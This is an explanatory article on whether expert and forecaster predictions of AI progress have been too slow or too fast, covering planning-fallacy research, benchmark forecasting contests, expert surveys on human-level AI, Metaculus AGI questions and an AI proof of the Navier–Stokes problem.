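# The argument that AI progress has outrun expert and forecaster predictions

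## The planning fallacy and the case against it

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some high level of ability, such as doing all the work that people do. Researchers give these forecasts in surveys, hobbyists and professional forecasters post them on prediction sites, and a few groups develop them through models or written scenarios. The dates matter because a government that expects human-level AI in five years needs to act differently this year than one that expects it in forty.

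People who publish an AI timeline are often told to push it back, because big projects run late and their planners seldom allow for it. Psychologists call this error the planning fallacy. The opposite advice comes from people who have checked how earlier AI forecasts turned out. They argue that today's dates are more likely to be too late than too early, because AI systems improved faster on some well-known tests than forecasters had expected.

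### The fallacy and the evidence for it

The term "planning fallacy" comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which the two psychologists wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency and published in a journal in 1979. They separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what the forecaster knows about similar cases. For someone predicting a new novel's sales, the first includes its author, plot and style, and the second is how other novels of its type have sold. Predicting from the details of the case is now usually called the inside view, and predicting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view. The similar cases are the reference class.

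Kahneman and Tversky attribute the planning fallacy to taking the inside view of one's own plans. A building opens on time only if the deliveries arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. Planners ignore each mishap because it is unlikely, but the small chances add up. With ten independent hazards of 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners who add a margin for delays usually add too little because they stay too close to their original estimate.

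In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) also stress that people commit the fallacy when they trust their own schedule while knowing that most similar projects ran late. A project that overruns for reasons nobody could have known about is not an example of the fallacy.

Their first experiment used 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer phoned each student and asked for a best guess of the submission date, then for the date if "everything went as well as it possibly could", and for the date if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days as their best guess and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their best-guess date, and only 48.7% finished even by their worst-case date. The averages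 slightly understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

Students who predicted that they would take longer did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A forecast can be heavily biased in one direction and still be quite informative, in which case it makes sense to correct for the bias rather than discard the forecast.

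People are still overoptimistic when asked for probabilities. In another study by Buehler's group, which Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recounts, students named the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% finished by those dates. Reminding people of their own history also does little to reduce the bias. In a later experiment in the 1994 paper, students recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, but still made overly optimistic forecasts for a new assignment. The bias went away only when they also had to work out how that history applied to the new assignment. Their forecasts were then too late as often as too early, but no more accurate.

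According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, but paying them to finish quickly makes it worse.

### Predicting other people's work

These findings all concern people forecasting their own tasks. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 other students as observers to predict when someone else would finish a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Each observer saw one person's own prediction, along with that person's plans, past completion times, or both. On average, the people doing the assignment expected to need 5.5 days and the observers expected them to need 8.5, while the actual time was 6.8 days.

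The observers overestimated how long the work would take by 1.7 days, while the people doing it underestimated by 1.3 days. The observers were more cautious but no more accurate. The two groups drew on different information. When explaining their forecasts, 48% of the observers mentioned the person's past performance, compared with 2.4% of the people doing the task. The observers were also about four times as likely to think of things that might go wrong.

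This is hard to reconcile with the advice in *Planning Fallacy* to ask an experienced outsider because outsiders are often much more accurate as well as less optimistic. The observers at Waterloo were undergraduates with a page of notes, which may explain the difference. But the people they were judging also happened to finish this assignment well ahead of their usual habit, so anyone who relied on their record was bound to predict too late a finish. An outside view will be wrong in this way whenever the past record is unrepresentative of the current task. Buehler and colleagues accordingly do not expect observers to overestimate every time. When a task runs slower than its predecessors, observers should underestimate how long it will take.

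### The argument for later dates

Applied to AI, the planning fallacy yields an argument along these lines:

1. People who estimate how long a project will take tend to underestimate, even when they know that similar projects ran late.
2. Building human-level AI is a project of this sort.
3. People who publish AI timelines reach their dates as planners do, by picturing the steps in order and leaving out delays they cannot name.
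4. Therefore published AI timelines are too short, and forecasters should move them later.

The experiments support premise 1, but premises 2 and 3 need other support. The observer experiment also gives a reason to doubt premise 3, since many people who forecast AI are not building it.

Premise 3 is easiest to defend for written scenarios. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how people lose control of AI around the end of 2027. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, admired the scenario but objected in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy. Wars, tariffs and new laws get in the way, and Harms argues that surprises can slow progress more than they can speed it up. The scenario may be more likely than any other single story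 and still be too fast as a forecast. Harms put the even-odds date around 2030 or 2031, about three or four years later than in the scenario.

The experiments on student theses show which way to correct a forecast, but not how much to correct one about AI. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Cotra complained that Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo thought of the law as adding about three years, while the opposing view was that one should multiply the whole wait. The choice hardly matters for a forecast of four years, but doubling a forecast of twenty years adds twenty more. Kokotajlo also denied that the planning fallacy affects forecasts that extend a trend, which challenges premise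 3 itself.

### The argument for earlier dates

The counter-argument starts from forecasts instead of projects:

1. Forecasters predicted when AI systems would reach certain milestones, or how well they would score by a given date.
2. The systems reached those milestones sooner than predicted.
3. The errors share a direction: across AI forecasts in general, the misses fall mostly on the slow side. *(Disputed.)*
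4. The direction will persist: today's forecasts err the same way. *(Disputed.)*
5. Therefore forecasters should move their current forecasts earlier.

Premises 1 and 2 are documented for some tests. Premise 3 depends on which forecasts one counts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of an AI tournament on the prediction site Metaculus in which forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Premise 4 can fail even if premise 3 holds, because forecasters tend to adjust after public embarrassment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts of test scores were mostly close.

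This argument also takes an outside view, but it compares today's AI forecasts with earlier AI forecasts, while the argument for later dates compares AI with other projects. Kahneman and Tversky suggested something similar for new technologies, where no two projects look alike. They proposed comparing the percentages by which projects overran their costs rather than the costs themselves, since the size of planners' errors may be comparable even when nothing else is. But they also warned that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant past data, and one of their examples of an essentially unique problem was predicting the date of a cure for leukemia. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive looks more like that than like predicting when a student will finish a thesis.

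Both arguments can be right. A laboratory may ship every model three months behind its own schedule and still surprise outside forecasters, who expected each model three years later.

### Measuring a miss

Premise 2 is that milestones came "sooner than predicted", which cannot be judged from a single predicted number. Suppose the best AI system in January correctly answers 20 of the 100 questions on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI systems. A forecaster then predicts the best score in December. The forecaster thinks a score above 40 is as likely as one below it, and gives a 5% chance to a score above 60. The median forecast is therefore 40. If the December score is 60, it falls at the 95th percentile of the forecast, because the forecaster had put 95% of the probability on lower scores.

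The forecaster might have reached the median of 40 by thinking about what this year's systems lack. Someone taking the outside view would look at how much scores on other new benchmarks had risen in their first year. If the typical rise was 30 points, they would forecast 50.

A result 20 points from the median forecast does not by itself show that the forecaster was poorly calibrated. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, so about one result in twenty should land above the forecaster's 95th percentile. If the questions were independent, such a forecaster would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of seeing five such results in ten questions. But AI benchmarks are not independent, since one better model can raise the scores on all of them at once, so ten surprises may be only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Steinhardt (2022),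 in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the results of a forecasting contest with the forecasters' full distributions as well as their point estimates, and found two of the four results in the far tails.

When AI progresses faster than a forecaster expected, the date a system reaches a milestone falls at a low percentile of the forecast for that date, while a system's score falls at a high percentile of the forecast for that score.

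### Scored forecasts and revised forecasts

In the invented case, somebody can compare the forecast with the actual score in December and see whether the forecaster was right and, if not, how large the error was.

Most forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, cannot yet be checked against an outcome. Suppose a forecaster asked in 2022 gave 2050 as the median date, and gave 2035 when asked again in 2026. The revision shows only that the forecaster changed their mind. The old forecast will prove much worse than the new one if AGI arrives in 2036, but better if it arrives in 2055. A revision is evidence of an error only to the extent that there is reason to trust the newer forecast more, for instance because it rests on test results that nobody had in 2022. Published AGI dates have moved a good deal, but each move supports premise 2 only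 if there is such a reason.

The forecasters have no past success with the same question that would justify trusting their newer forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this point about AI experts, who know the systems well but have no track record on AGI. The review also describes a "moving horizon", a tendency to predict that AGI is about 15 to 25 years away whatever the year, though this finding rests on a small set of predictions.

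A few AGI forecasts can already be judged, and they count against the counter-argument. In *AI Timelines*, Erdil recalls at second hand that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010, which was too early. But until AGI exists, the only forecasts that can be proved wrong are those that named too early a date. The failed forecasts will therefore all fit the planning fallacy, even if forecasters tend to predict AGI too late.

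## Forecasts of benchmark scores and mathematical milestones

The clearest early evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

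### Steinhardt's contest

MATH is a set of school competition problems, and the best system solved 6.9% of them when the contest opened. The forecasters' point estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%.

The other two misses were small. On a video recognition benchmark, the forecasters expected 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. But progress was slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well a system recognises pictures altered to fool it. The best score was 66.6%, against an expected 70.4%.

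The forecasting error on MATH looks even larger when measured in years. The forecasters expected scores of about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. A straight line between the last two points crosses 50.3% in late May 2025, so that score was reached about two years and eleven months early. Steinhardt had thought even this forecast too optimistic, and wrote in 2021 that a rise from 7% to over 50% in four years was a big surprise.

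The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google language model. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic for 2022.

They would still have been badly wrong for 2023, when the best score was 69.6% against the 21% they had forecast in 2021. Because a record score cannot fall, their 2021 forecasts for the next two years were also too low, by at least 38 points for 2024 and at least 17 for 2025.

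Hypermind's interface also capped how widely forecasters could spread their probability, so their misses look more extreme than they would have if the forecasts had matched their real beliefs. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, later thought that a wider spread might have prevented the miss on MMLU but very probably not the one on MATH. Forecasters were also poorly paid, at roughly $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast of MATH in 2026 with no cap on the spread. They gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by then.

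Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have predicted less accurately than the Hypermind forecasters. The evidence was Steinhardt's own surprise and a few anecdotes, including one about a person who had called MATH a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do. No researchers had registered forecasts that could be scored.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023, and the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. That miss was avoidable, because their median in July 2022 was 72.5% and Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two published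 methods should already give about 74%.

Forecasters who had just seen Minerva score about four times the forecast seem to have corrected quickly, though the evidence is only two questions. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH was even slightly too high.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on political and economic events. The participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the average probability that each group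 had put on what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These misses are milder than those of Steinhardt's first round. If each benchmark figure is the probability given to a score at least as high as the actual one, the MATH result fell near the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast, inside a 90% interval. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was hardly a miss. The serious miss was the Olympiad, where superforecasters had put the odds against the actual result at more than forty to one.

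The MATH forecasts would have been less accurate without Minerva. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. They raised their forecasts after learning of that score, but the 2024 result was still high relative to their revised forecasts.

The same tournament produced large errors in the opposite direction. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

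So these forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture depend on building and running physical plants, which is much more like the projects in the planning-fallacy literature than raising a test score is.

The climate questions also make the experts' apparent advantage on AI harder to interpret. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of their success on AI may come from enthusiasm for their own field. On questions within the experts' own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

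Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

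### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been closer. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most came to the survey through its newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
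|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. The same model scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters expected a further gain of 16 points and the actual gain was nine. Epoch AI calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, which is generous given that the result was almost 13 points above the median forecast. Still, forecasters as biased as those of 2021 would not have overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified or come within a point on FrontierMath.

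The forecasters were also an unusual group, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what most researchers would have predicted. Within the group, though, those who expected such machines to arrive later were no less accurate about benchmark scores, and if anything slightly more accurate.

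Outside the benchmarks, respondents' biggest miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year is $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

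Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. They overestimated public alarm, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger, ongoing survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each month the institute surveys a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the questions have not yet resolved, but two early results suggest that the panel is underestimating the pace of AI progress.

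One forecast concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark whose hardest level consists of very difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

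GPT-5.2's result is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. On a test that small, the 2026 forecast differed from the result by about three problems. The benchmark's problems also change over time, so a later model could score lower on a harder set, although the forecasting question will still resolve at 33% or more.

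The other result is more robust. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

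### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for each. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Between August and September of that year, experts on a forecasting panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

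Many of the doubters thought these problems require new concepts, which current AI could not supply. One mathematician contrasted them with Olympiad problems, which gifted teenagers solve in an afternoon with known techniques. Another respondent cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them.

In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine called it by a significant margin the most important proof an AI model had found, and reported that a computer had checked it in the programming language Lean. The proof shows that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American judged, with a mathematical reservation, that this solves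 the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it.

OpenAI's proof does not make the experts' 10% forecast another large miss, because of how the question resolves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helps run the panel, explains that a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Institute has recognised the solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require that at least two years pass after publication in a qualifying outlet, and that mathematicians generally accept the result. A proof would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. OpenAI's proof cannot qualify before autumn 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no".

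The experts will therefore get a good score for 2027. The panel uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

Mayland, who had read the rules, gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. Some of the other low forecasters also mentioned the two-year wait. The median of 10% therefore mixes opinions about mathematics and procedure, which makes it poor evidence for either side. The 20% for 2030 is more informative and now looks too low, although the wait could still delay an award past 2030, since the Clay Institute took more than seven years to award the Poincaré prize.

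Mayland's 40% forecast drew heavily on a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. The press later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Forecasters who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. The window closed in mid-2026 with the problem still open, so Hassabis had been too optimistic about DeepMind's own project, as the planning fallacy would suggest, but as a prediction about the field his statement was only about two months off.

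Credit for the Navier–Stokes work is still disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned how OpenAI so quickly reconstructed an approach he and Levent Alpöge had been developing. OpenAI denies having used their private prompts. The dispute hardly affects the panel's question, in which "substantially assist" means that five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to exist without the AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using OpenAI's coding model throughout, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

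Metaculus forecasters were less surprised that a problem was solved than the panel's figures might suggest. In *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which did not require AI to be involved, 182 forecasters had put the chance at 58%. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 225 forecasters gave 40%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 23% chance of an AI solution before 2028, which is probably a little high because AI was more likely to solve the next problem the longer it stayed open.

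A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had answered the question, and OpenAI's proof may not count because mathematicians worked on it alongside the AI.

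## Dates for human-level AI in expert surveys and on Metaculus

Forecast dates for human-level AI have changed a lot in ten years, though not steadily and not always to earlier dates. The best-known come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Metaculus has collected forecasts continuously since 2020.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. It approached authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2016, when 352 answered, and again in 2022, when 738 did. In 2023 it widened the list to six venues, offered each respondent $50 and got 2,778 answers, a response rate of 15%. The wider list made little difference, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that dates for human-level AI differed by about three months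 between authors from the two original conferences and the rest.

Some respondents got a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others got one about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about when such machines will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts them.

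Half the respondents say how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person thus supplies three points that pair a year with a probability. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the analysts then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to those points, which gives each person a probability for every year. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year.

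The published date is the year in which respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, which may differ from the date a typical respondent would give. If two people give HLMI a 95% chance by 2047 and two others give it 5%, the average is 50%, even though none of the four gave a probability near 50%.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
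| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a period that included the release of GPT-3. It then moved by 13 years in the about fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out. The FAOL date first moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, ending 20 years earlier than in 2016. The dates for a 10% chance moved slightly later between 2016 and 2023, from 2025 to 2027 for HLMI and from 2036 to 2037 for FAOL.

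The surveys also cover narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Between 2022 and 2023 the task dates moved earlier, but only by one year on average. This need not contradict the 13-year shift for HLMI, which arrives only once machines can do the hardest task. But it does mean that researchers had not become more optimistic about everything.

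### How the milestones turned out

Some of the tasks have since become possible, so the respondents' predictions can be tested. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the predictions for 32 of the tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, using the median date each panel had given.

The 2016 panel did well. AI had reached six milestones four or five years sooner than the panel expected, but had not reached six others whose forecast dates had passed. It reached several more within about a year of the forecast date. The panel correctly predicted that AI would write good high-school history essays in 2023.

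The 2022 panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the panel expected, and had reached three of those before the survey. The panel predicted that AI would beat top poker professionals in 2027, but a program had already done so in 2019. It also predicted 2025 for grouping unfamiliar images and for writing simple Python programs, both of which Alexander dates to 2021.

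Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about things AI could already do, and so read the questions as harder than they were. Alexander therefore looked separately at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these to take four to ten years.

The count of nine forecasts that were too late and none that were too early still exaggerates the bias. The earliest date that the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so none of its forecasts could have proved too early by 2023. The size of the misses is better evidence, because in eight of the nine cases the panel had given AI less than a 10% chance of succeeding so soon.

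Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and give about the same number whenever they are asked. In his table, 27 of the 32 dates moved later between 2016 and 2022, and the median shift was three years. If people say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the milestone is reached in 2023, the first group will seem to have predicted it well and the second badly, even if neither knew anything about the problem.

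In mathematics, AI progress since 2023 has outpaced the panels' long-range forecasts. The 2016 panel expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, in 2051, and the 2022 panel expected this in 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. The 2016 panel's date was therefore about 26 years too late and the 2022 panel's about two. Alexander's even score for the 2016 panel excludes this miss because it covers only milestones that had happened or come due by 2023.

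In 2023 AI Impacts added a harder question to its survey, asking when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, could solve one without further human input. In a 2024 preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues report a forecast of 27 years, or 2050.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024, but the results didn't come out until 2026. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), more than 1,000 researchers took part, and their median date for the unsolved problem was about 2054. After a year of rapid progress, the expected wait had grown to roughly 30 years.

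OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than two years later. Todd notes that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026. A strict grader could object that mathematicians worked on the Navier–Stokes proof alongside the models, but that objection would have to apply to a great many proofs for a forecast of 2050 to remain credible.

Survey respondents have also continued to predict future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the 2023 panel still expected the simple Python milestone in about 2025.

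### How far the wording moves the answers

In all three surveys, the FAOL date was more than 60 years later than the HLMI date. Occupations consist of tasks, so anyone who thinks that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 should not expect some occupations to remain beyond them until 2116. Different people answered the two questions, so the respondents did not contradict themselves, but the two groups were random samples of the same researchers and should have had about the same beliefs.

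Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some people may have estimated when machines would actually take over the jobs, although the question is only about when this would be feasible.

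Forecasts also depend on the answer format. In 2023, people who named the years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years when asked for the number of years, but a 30% chance within 20 years when asked for the probability. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally.

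Changing the question format moves the HLMI date by 17 years, more than the date moved between 2022 and 2023. The shift between those years was still real, because AI Impacts used both formats in both surveys. Among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, the typical expected wait fell by about 12 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers changed their minds than evidence for any particular date.

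The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 data. The gamma curve fits some people's answers very badly, but replacing it with a curve through all three of a person's points hardly changed the overall result. Adamczewski made two other changes that mattered much more, pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and taking the median probability in each year instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

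Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better method, and pooling two inconsistent sets of answers does not make them consistent, so 2073 should not be treated as a correction of 2047. But most people who cite the survey have seen only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

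The respondents also disagreed widely, which a single year does not show. In the pooled data, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus forecasters have usually thought harder about the subject than the experts surveyed, and they can revise their answers at any time. The site has two popular questions about AGI, each with a different definition of the term.

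The easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). As Alexander summarises it, the system must pass the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires it to build a Lego set, pass job interviews for programmers and answer questions in every field as well as a specialist. Under either definition, a single system must meet all the requirements, including a Turing test, in which human judges try to tell the machine from a person. The harder version of the test lasts two hours and allows pictures and sound, according to the copy of the rules in *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, another prediction site.

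80,000 Hours considers the harder definition both too strict and too lax. An AI that could do any office job would fail if it could not control a robot well enough to build the Lego set. But an AI could meet every condition and still be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea.

The easier question opened in January 2020. According to Alexander, its median forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. The median then rose by about 15 years, for no reason that Alexander could find. In spring 2022 it fell sharply again, to below its previous low.

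Commenters mostly attributed the second fall to PaLM, a Google language model released in April 2022. DeepMind followed in May with Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. PaLM used known methods with more computing power, and it improved about as much as published trends implied. One forecaster conceded that the results were predictable but said they still removed uncertainty. Another, ranked in the site's top 100, thought the crowd had been "wildly out of line" with progress before the drop. ChatGPT and GPT-4 later had little effect on the date.

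AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey between June and August, just after this drop, and the researchers' HLMI date had still barely moved since 2016. It moved only in the survey after ChatGPT's release. Perhaps surprisingly, the hobbyists reacted to the technical papers, while the researchers reacted to ChatGPT.

The harder question has fallen further overall. 80,000 Hours and Grace and colleagues give several of its past values, and the rest come from the question's own page:

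| Date of forecast | Median for the harder question |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50 years away |
| 2023 | 2039 |
| January 2025 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 |

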